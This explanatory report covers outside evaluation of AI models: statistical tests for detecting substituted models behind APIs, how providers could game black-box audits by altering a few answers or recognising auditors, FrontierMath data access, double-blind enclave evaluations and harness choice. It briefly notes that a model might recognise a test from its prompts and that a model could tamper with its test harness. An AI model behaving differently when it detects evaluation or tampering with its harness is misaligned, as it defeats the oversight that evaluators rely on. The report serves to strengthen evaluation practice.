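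LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* countered that the bias soon disappears as new votes come in. More votes do average out luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a customised version that voters really prefer and nobody can download.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a company must confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the public version.

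In an older case, from September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and claimed a score of 89.9% on MMLU. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis could not reproduce the claimed results with the published weights. It then got better results through a private API that Shumer provided, but they still fell short of his claims, and the firm could not confirm which model the API was serving.

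Outsiders could expose both mismatches quickly because anyone could download the weights. With a closed model, they can only compare one API with another.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Asking a model its name gives only weak evidence of which model the interface serves. Cai and colleagues gave three non-Meta models a hidden system prompt that told each of them it was Meta's LLaMA, and the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable.

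Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies statistically. The tester sends about 25 prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, and collects around ten replies to each prompt from both. To measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are, the tester counts the positions at which they contain the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

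D = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the API's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between trusted and API replies).

If both sources run the same model in the same way, a trusted reply resembles an API reply as much as it resembles another trusted reply, so D should be close to zero. If two trusted replies match in 12 positions on average, two API replies match in 14, and a mixed pair matches in 10, then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To see how large D could get by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. If the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

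In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial APIs that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded one of the providers, Together AI, whose APIs all passed. A positive result doesn't show what has changed or how much it matters. Differences in the text were only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding test.

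The test can also miss substitutions when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when a provider sent just 20% of requests to a quantised copy. It can also raise false alarms, because two honest companies may run the same weights with different software.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, addresses both problems. It calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the replies together, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that remain very surprising and compares that count with a threshold set by running genuine copies of the model under many settings. With 200 requests and a 10% mixture, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitute in 13 of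 16 settings. Across 26 apparently honest APIs, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

In one of the other settings, the method never detected the 10% mixture when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on the developer's own platform. This is a problem for outside evaluators, who will often want to tell neighbouring versions apart. The method also requires the weights of the advertised model, so it can't be used for closed models unless the lab runs the calculation itself.

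The Gao test needs only reference replies from a source the tester trusts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on resellers of closed models, with the official API as the reference, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. An evaluator could similarly save about 250 replies on the first day and compare them with a set collected on the last day and another from the released model. A difference would be a reason to question the lab but not to accuse it, because a new system prompt could also cause one. A pass would be limited evidence of a match, because the test covers only the prompts the evaluator tried.

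### What a gap in scores can show

Evaluators are more likely to suspect a change of model because a score has moved. Suppose that a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly before release, or 70%, and that the released model answers 124 correctly, or 62%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. The eight-point gap is 1.7 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, so it is too little to show that the models differ.

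More questions would help. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 70% and 62%, each model has to answer about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.08² ≈ 546 questions.

Many expert-written tests, GPQA-Diamond among them, are much smaller than that.

An evaluator who gives both models the same 200 questions can detect a smaller difference by comparing the results question by question. Suppose the models did equally well on 160 questions, only the earlier one got 28 of the rest right, and only the released one got the other 12 right. The scores are still 70% and 62%, but the questions on which the models agreed no longer add noise. The gap is now (28 − 12) / √40, or about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to show a difference. This calculation requires the result for every question, so an evaluator should save them all and ask the lab for its own question-by-question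 results.

A significant gap doesn't prove that the weights have changed, because a new filter or a shorter reasoning limit could also lower the score. Similar scores don't prove that the model is the same either. Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% on MMLU for Llama 3 70B and 77.84% for a quantised copy.

### When the lab can recognise the auditor

All of these tests rely on the API treating the evaluator like any other user. A company could recognise an evaluator's account or questions and respond differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case outside AI testing that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's public ad library. Meta found out which search terms they used, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, which made the problem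 look smaller than it was.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with no source of information besides the company's answers cannot detect when those answers didn't come from its real system. The company knows the questions and the pass mark, so if its real system would fail, it can look for a set of answers that would pass and return those. The auditor then sees exactly what a compliant company would have sent, and asking more questions doesn't help.

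A company may need to alter very few answers to change an audit's result. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a system approves people from two groups of 200. To hide one percentage point of the difference, the company needs to alter only two of the 400 answers. The auditor can include check questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company alters m of n answers and can't recognise the k check questions, the chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With 20 check questions and two altered answers out of 400, the chance is less than 10%.

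Black-box audits are easier to game when the model is large. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that a company whose model is flexible enough can always game such an audit without losing much accuracy, and recommends that regulators get more than black-box access.

Researchers have proposed several defences. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor compares the answers with what an honest company's system could plausibly produce. This works only while the company doesn't know what the auditor expects. Godinot and colleagues hide the audit questions in a much larger set. The company has to answer the whole set and commit to its answers, and the auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve the ones it wants without revealing which they are. The company can still cheat, but it has to alter many more answers, which makes the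 cheating easier to detect.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the product that ordinary users see. In their experiment with census data, the auditor checked 127 of 750 queries against the second source and caught manipulation 70% of the time, even though the two sources did not match perfectly. The auditor must also estimate independently how closely the sources should match, because a company that supplies this estimate can pass off its manipulation as ordinary noise.

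These results mostly concern yes-or-no decisions, such as who gets a loan, and they are not evidence that any AI lab has answered evaluators dishonestly. But the same reasoning applies to capability tests. A lab could lower a worrying score on a 200-question test from 70% to 62% by spoiling only 16 answers. An evaluator of an unreleased model also has no second source until the lab releases it, so the best check has to wait.

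### What to ask for

Before testing starts, an evaluator should ask the lab for a version name that refers to one frozen checkpoint, and for a written promise not to change it during testing. The lab could also record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. An evaluator can't confirm through an ordinary API that the hash matches the model being served, but an inspector could check later, so a false statement would be riskier for the lab. The frozen version should stay available for some months after release so that others can repeat the tests.

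The evaluator also needs a record of the active safeguards and settings, including the filters, system prompt, temperature and any quantisation, along with the date of every change. Tests with the safeguards off are better evidence of what the model could do if someone stole it or got past its filters, while tests with them on are better evidence of what customers will get. A report should state whether the safeguards were on.

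After release, the evaluator should repeat some of the tests on the public model, preferably through an ordinary customer account that the lab has no reason to treat differently. If the original score was 70%, a repeat with a separate set of 200 questions would reliably detect only a drop of about 13 points, so it makes sense to reuse the original questions and compare the text of the replies as well. The public model's filters will block some dangerous questions. For those, the evaluator has to either use harmless questions that test similar skills or ask the lab for an exemption, which means relying on the lab's word again.

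## Keeping the test questions from the lab and the weights from the evaluator

An evaluator who tests a closed model through the lab's API sends the lab every question. The lab could instead give the evaluator the weights to run privately, but if they leaked, anyone could use the model without the lab's safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no lab that has given an outsider a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret. Evaluators therefore usually accept the risk of exposing their questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods neglect evaluators' privacy in particular.

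With an open-weight model, the evaluator can choose whose servers to run it on. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks to keep its data secure. On public tests, the model did equally well there and on DeepSeek's own API. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch used only 100 of 290 private questions, which made the margin of error about 1.7 times as large.

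### What a lab could do with the questions

A lab that sees the test questions could train on them, perhaps by accident if stored API traffic ends up in a later training set. The next model's score would then partly reflect memorization. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models, which they read as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of them. They also cite a 2026 study in which leaks inflated scores more when more material had leaked and when the model was larger.

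A lab that keeps the questions can also search for them in later traffic. It could then recognise an evaluator who repeats the test from an ordinary customer account and treat that account differently. This would defeat the best check on whether the public model matches the one the evaluator tested.

Finally, the lab could adjust its safeguards, which is often what everyone wants. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes helping developers strengthen their systems as one purpose of its testing. After CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But if a lab blocks only the prompts it has seen, a repeat of the same test would show an improvement that would hardly hinder real attackers. An evaluator can guard against this by holding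 back some prompts and using them to test the fix.

Labs usually deal with these worries by promising not to log an evaluator's traffic. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such promises, along with contracts, have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may well be true, but an evaluator can't check it.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

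In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems by email. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2%. On December 20 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, which differed from Epoch's own later results. In a new version of its paper that day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

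A contractor for Epoch then complained in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments and said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and there was only a "verbal agreement" that it would not train on them.

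Epoch AI set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset in future.

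Besiroglu had mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch was still preparing it, and OpenAI was going to receive those 50 questions without the solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Several commenters thought the promise not to train on the problems missed the main point. A lab that has the problems can raise its score without training on them, by testing every experimental model on them and keeping the changes that help. Other labs could not do this with FrontierMath. One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody could verify it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Besiroglu's original comment had pointed out that labs themselves benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. This argument has some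 merit, but it gives a lab more reason to avoid training on a test than to avoid using it to decide which changes to keep.

By 2026 the held-out problems allowed a rough check. FrontierMath then had a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder extension, Tier 4. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
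|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch saw no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, and found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. These results are some evidence against a large advantage, but the check is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so Epoch would need an advantage of about 21 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison also assumes that both groups of problems are equally hard. The Tier 4 scores suggest that the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage. Epoch could test this with models from labs that never had the problems, since a similar gap in their scores would suggest that the two groups differ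 in difficulty.

In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all the questions and lacked only the solutions to the held-out ones, which a lab could pay mathematicians to work out. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld the 20 questions as well as their solutions, but it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after the API kept timing out, so the questions reached OpenAI's servers. Their secrecy then depended on how OpenAI handled the data, as it does for any held-out question once it has been used to test a lab's closed model.

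Keeping questions secret also means that fewer people can check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the questions had been public, outsiders would probably have caught some of these errors sooner. Secrecy also doesn't help when the answer is already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about.

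### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026 a group of organisations published a method that hides the questions from the lab and the weights from the evaluator. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each used it to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied the program that coordinated the tests, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied AVERI's prompts.

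The method relies on a secure enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as a protected slice of a processor and its memory. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the processor, which derives a private signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Programs inside the enclave can read the data, but the company that owns the computer can't, even if it physically inspects the memory.

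Encryption would achieve little if a program inside the enclave sent the questions to the lab. Each side therefore uses attestation to check what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the layer below computes its hash. The chip signs all the hashes together with a random number that the user has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only if both checks pass. The user can get the expected hashes by building the software from its public source code, or trust someone else to do so.

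This would be enough if both sides showed each other all their code. But the lab's inference code, the program that runs the model, contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's code may reveal its methods. OpenMined's software lets either side hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The other side can then approve code it can't fully read, because the hidden parts can't send anything out.

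The procedure has seven steps.

1. The lab prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code.
2. One side starts the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides request the signed report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange a mock model and mock questions to work with.
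5. Both upload their code and secret files.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that any hidden parts use only permitted functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they chose beforehand, or to both.

AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons. They covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies, and had its own staff grade them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and took no payment, as MINT Research noted in a summary of AI governance news. Singapore's institute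 used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The computing overhead was probably small. NVIDIA measured a slowdown of less than 5% from encryption on its H100 processor, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main burden. That burden should shrink if later tests can reuse the same contracts and code.

Enclaves could also make labs more willing to grant white-box access, though with higher overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers enclave hosting, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain that lets evaluators record and alter a model's internal activity without taking the weights away. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33 to 38% for this work.

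### What AVERI had to take on trust

Gemini's inference code relied on Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions did not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. In principle, the code outside the list could have copied the prompts, which is the leak the list is meant to prevent.

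Google owned the model and also ran the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud company as long as that company doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. Outsiders had validated the process that builds the enclave's operating system, but they could not rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys.

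Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is more than the pilot could establish. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and it had little to gain from doing so, because Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been generally available for a year.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial of the approach, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The setup was more independent, but less was at stake because the trial used public stand-ins for the secret material.

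| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unused private prompts |
| Cloud service | Microsoft's | Google's |
| Attestation service | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's | Google's |
| Model's design | Fully visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |

The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. A stronger test would use real secrets, as in 2026, with a cloud and attestation service that neither side owns. This seems feasible, since some labs already rent computers from other companies.

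Model size is a harder problem. Flash-Lite fitted on one H100, but the largest models need many processors. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an enclave prototype for safety benchmarks, noted that enclaves did not then support multiple graphics processors. Linking processors also creates new ways to leak secrets, because the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model. Researchers have broken enclaves, for instance by exploiting such indirect signals, so users need a way to reject versions with known flaws.

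### What the two sides still have to agree

An enclave with fully inspected code would establish who can read the questions and the weights, and which approved program produced the replies. It would also make an audit harder to game, because the lab would have to supply the model without seeing the questions and couldn't change individual replies afterwards. But the lab could still supply an unusually cautious version of the model, and the model might recognise a test from the wording of the prompts. The evaluator could check for a substitution by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the replies statistically.

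The approval step gives the lab a formal veto over the evaluator's harness. In an ordinary API test, an evaluator can rewrite its scaffold without asking anyone, but here the lab has to approve any new code before it runs. Good elicitation usually takes many rounds of changes, so a slow reviewer could lower the score without refusing anything. The two sides could agree in advance on a general-purpose scaffold that the evaluator can adjust through settings and prompts, or set a deadline for reviews.

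The method is poorly suited to agents that use the internet because it works by closing off routes out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could still make dangerous cyber tests safer, since a model that tampered with its harness would change the hash and stop the test. But their attestation procedure measures software as it loads, so detecting a change during a run would need additional checks.

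Keeping prompts secret can also delay repairs. When a prompt draws out instructions for a weapon, the lab can fix the problem faster if it sees the prompt, but the evaluator then can't use that prompt as a secret question again. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts partly so that it can replace used ones. An agreement could let the evaluator show the lab a few of the prompts that exposed failures and keep the rest secret for a later test.

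The enclave sends results only to the agreed recipients, and the contract governs what they publish. The organisations published their method but no score for Gemini, so the public did not learn how safely the model had responded. The two sides could instead agree before the run to publish the score whatever it is. The enclave could sign the score along with the hashes of the code and weights, so that outsiders could check that nobody had altered the score. The signature would not show that the questions were good, or that this was the only run.

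## Choosing the prompts, tools and scaffold

An evaluator with a model and a set of questions still needs software to connect them. The evaluator can write its own, use a general-purpose scaffold, or run the agent software that the lab gives its customers. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI argued that the choice should depend on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### OpenAI's guidance

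| Claim | Harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The setup, any advice on elicitation, the cost, and why the setup is realistic |
| Comparison: one model outperforms another | One harness for both models, or a fixed set that the evaluator picks beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup and its known limitations |
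| Safeguard strength: the safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for that attacker | The active safeguards, and the attacker's assumed methods, harness and effort |

A harness that suits one claim can be wrong for another. OpenAI considers METR's small, fixed set of scaffolds a good choice for comparing models. But a shared scaffold may lack a feature that one model needs, and that model's score would then understate what it can do. Safeguard tests need a strong setup because attackers also build harnesses.

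OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software, as a "common floor", though they can try other harnesses too. It also sends them specific advice on how to get the most out of its models. Building a separate harness for every model and task would test capability most thoroughly, but OpenAI calls that impractical. Its guidance does not cover tests of whether a model misbehaves, because OpenAI thinks the effect of the harness on those tests needs more research.

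### The argument for the lab's harness

The argument has three premises:

1. A weak harness understates what a model can do.
2. The lab knows its model best, so its harness is probably a strong one.
3. Users are likely to run the model in that harness, so testing it there is more realistic.

If all three are true, outside evaluators should run the lab's harness.

Poor scaffolding can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its underlying ability. An early set of elicitation guidelines from METR classes such failures as "spurious" and easy to fix. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the task instructions, or an agent may submit an answer without checking it because it wasn't told how much of its budget was left.

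OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5's performance on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack generates more than that. Some harnesses therefore use compaction, which condenses the earlier history while trying to keep what the task still needs. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction. OpenAI published the comparison as a chart and did not state the size of the difference or the number of runs in the text.

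The choice of measure can also hide a harness's effect. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that the model passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on its cyber ranges, counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would pass a scenario 97% of the time. A harness that tripled the model's success rate to 60% would raise the pass rate by only three percentage points.

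The first premise supports using a strong harness, whoever wrote it. The second is about the lab's harness in particular, and the evidence for it is mixed. Labs train models to suit their own software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) calls the model the company's first "natively trained" to work through compaction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding in Codex. An outsider whose scaffold stops when the history gets too long would miss an ability that OpenAI trained into GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The outsider could add compaction to its own scaffold, but it would need to know that the model relies on it.

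The best-known evidence for the premise is the jump in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score when Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* also reports results for three other Claude models. The table shows scores from before the Princeton team corrected its grading. The last column divides each difference by its standard error, treating the two runs as independent samples of 45 tasks.

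| Model | Princeton's scaffold | Claude Code | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +1.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +1.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −0.8 |

Only the Opus 4.5 difference is clearly larger than chance could produce, although a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. The apparent advantage of Princeton's scaffold for Opus 4.1 may be noise. Opus 4.1 was by far the most expensive model to run in Claude Code, at $332, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. The Princeton team had assumed it could swap models within one scaffold without much loss. It now thinks labs have a systematic advantage in building scaffolds.

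METR got a different result in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared the labs' harnesses with the two scaffolds METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

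METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks, then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, effectively a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

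METR took some care to give the labs' harnesses a fair chance. Where they did much worse than its own scaffolds, the researcher read the transcripts and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. The remaining failures suggested that the labs' harnesses brought no improvement because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

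The comparison has limits. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex. It doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be large. Both models also date from 2025, and labs have since had another year to fit their models to their harnesses.

Opus 4.5 therefore did much better with Claude Code in one comparison and no better in the other. The tasks differed, but so did the scaffolds that Claude Code was compared with, and METR's may have been better than Princeton's for this model. The second premise looks like a good default for an evaluator whose own scaffold is untested, but it is weaker for one that has spent years building scaffolds.

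The third premise has public support. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in what people can do with AI came from Claude Code and Codex, so METR's measurements miss it. The post wrongly said that METR had never tested models in those harnesses, and METR staff corrected this in the comments. But its suggestion that METR report results from both kinds of harness is still good.

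How realistic a lab's harness is depends on the user. Codex is realistic for a programmer who works in it, but less so for a company that builds its own product on the API. A lab may also have several harnesses. The *Agents’ Last Exam* page from Snorkel AI, which runs AI benchmarks, includes results for a test in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 16 of the 101 tasks (15.8%) in Codex and 8 (7.9%) in ChatGPT. Chance could explain a gap that size, but an evaluator who wanted to test Astra "as people use it" would still have to choose which users' harness to run.

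The premises make a good case for including the lab's harness when the claim is about capability. The extra run can reveal an ability that the evaluator's scaffold missed, without erasing any that the evaluator has already found. Its main drawback is that it takes time the evaluator could have spent improving its own scaffold. The premises don't show that the lab's harness should be the only one used, or that it suits comparisons between labs.

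### Four objections

One objection is that labs train models in their own harnesses, so the score partly reflects that training. This matters little for a capability claim if people can get both the model and the harness, because what the two can do together is a real ability, however the lab produced it. The objection is much stronger against a claim about the model alone. A company that puts the model into its own software may get worse results than the lab's score suggests, and only testing the model in a second harness would show how much worse.

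The lab can also change its harness. Agent software gets frequent updates, and a new version may have different prompts or handle errors differently. Snorkel AI lists the harness version beside each result on its leaderboard for long coding projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 31.6% with Codex 0.153.3 and 29.1% with Codex 0.159.2. The second run also used a lower reasoning effort, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether the update affected the score. But without the version numbers, readers would not know that the software had changed.

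An evaluator can deal with most of this by using a single version of the harness throughout. That is easiest when the harness's code is public, as with the command-line version of Codex, because the evaluator can keep a copy. But if part of a harness runs on the lab's servers, the lab can still change that part without changing the version number on the evaluator's machine.

The most serious objection to comparing models on one lab's harness is that the harness favours that lab's own models. OpenAI suggests the command-line version of Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents from different companies. Its code is public, so anyone can see how it works, but that doesn't make it neutral, because OpenAI optimises some of its models for Codex and its competitors presumably don't optimise theirs for it.

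Testing each model in its own lab's harness avoids that bias, but it compares whole products. OpenAI accepts this and asks evaluators to label such results as comparisons between systems. The ranking can depend on which product the evaluator picks. In Snorkel AI's spreadsheet test, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code passed 7.9% of tasks, level with Astra in ChatGPT but well behind Astra in Codex.

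A third party's harness may also suit some models better than others. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, although METR had not tuned either scaffold for a particular company's models. The best approach is probably to choose a fixed set of harnesses before seeing any results, as OpenAI recommends in its guidance. A set with one harness from each lab and one or two from outsiders would show whether the ranking of models stays the same across harnesses.

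Finally, a lab's advice on elicitation can steer what the evaluator tries. An evaluator with a week of access will probably follow the lab's instructions first and may never get to its own ideas. Even honest advice can have this effect, because the lab's staff know most about the uses they trained the model for. By trying its own ideas, the evaluator might have found an ability the staff never thought to look for.

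Going without the lab's advice would usually be worse. In its early guidelines, METR expected labs to have significantly better agents than it could offer. A lab wants a high score on a public coding benchmark, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Advice that raises the score on a dangerous-abilities test goes against the lab's commercial interest, which is a reason to trust the advice, so the greater risk in those tests is that the lab leaves out something that would raise the score.

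An evaluator can limit how much a lab's advice steers it by trying its own approach before reading the lab's. It can also treat the advice as optional. METR (2026) did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting results from its own ReAct scaffold although OpenAI had supplied a Codex setup guide.

### Using the harness without giving up control

Several of these objections are about who controls the harness. When an evaluator runs a lab's software, either the evaluator or the lab can make the decisions that determine how the software behaves.

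| Decision | The evaluator uses the lab's harness | The lab controls the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The evaluator picks one and keeps a copy | The lab can update it during the test |
| Changes | The evaluator can edit prompts, tools and code | The lab makes the changes or has to approve them |
| Alternatives | The evaluator can run other harnesses too | The lab allows only its own |
| Records | The evaluator saves everything the model reads and writes | The lab decides which records to share |

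METR's comparison shows why the right to change the harness matters. To run Claude Code and Codex unattended, METR added messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left, and made the software retry requests that timed out. METR thought further small changes, such as a prompt telling agents not to give up early, could have improved performance moderately. An evaluator who had to use the software exactly as the lab shipped it could wrongly conclude that a model lacked an ability when it only needed a different prompt.

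Even when an outsider controls the harness, a model that its lab trained for Codex will still have an advantage in Codex, and the only remedy is to use another harness as well. OpenAI's request for a baseline in Codex is compatible with the middle column of the table, as long as evaluators can modify the software and add their own.

### When a scaffold changes the question

Full records matter because a scaffold can alter a test without anyone intending it. The clearest evidence comes from tests of model behaviour, which OpenAI's guidance mostly leaves aside. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models 2,617 questions in each of four configurations and collected 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main methods before collecting the data, which left less room to choose the analysis that gave the most striking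 result.

The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the first configuration, the model answered directly. The second was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools, and the third added a critic, another copy of the model that reviewed the answer. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call.

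The table shows the percentage of safe answers when models answered directly, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
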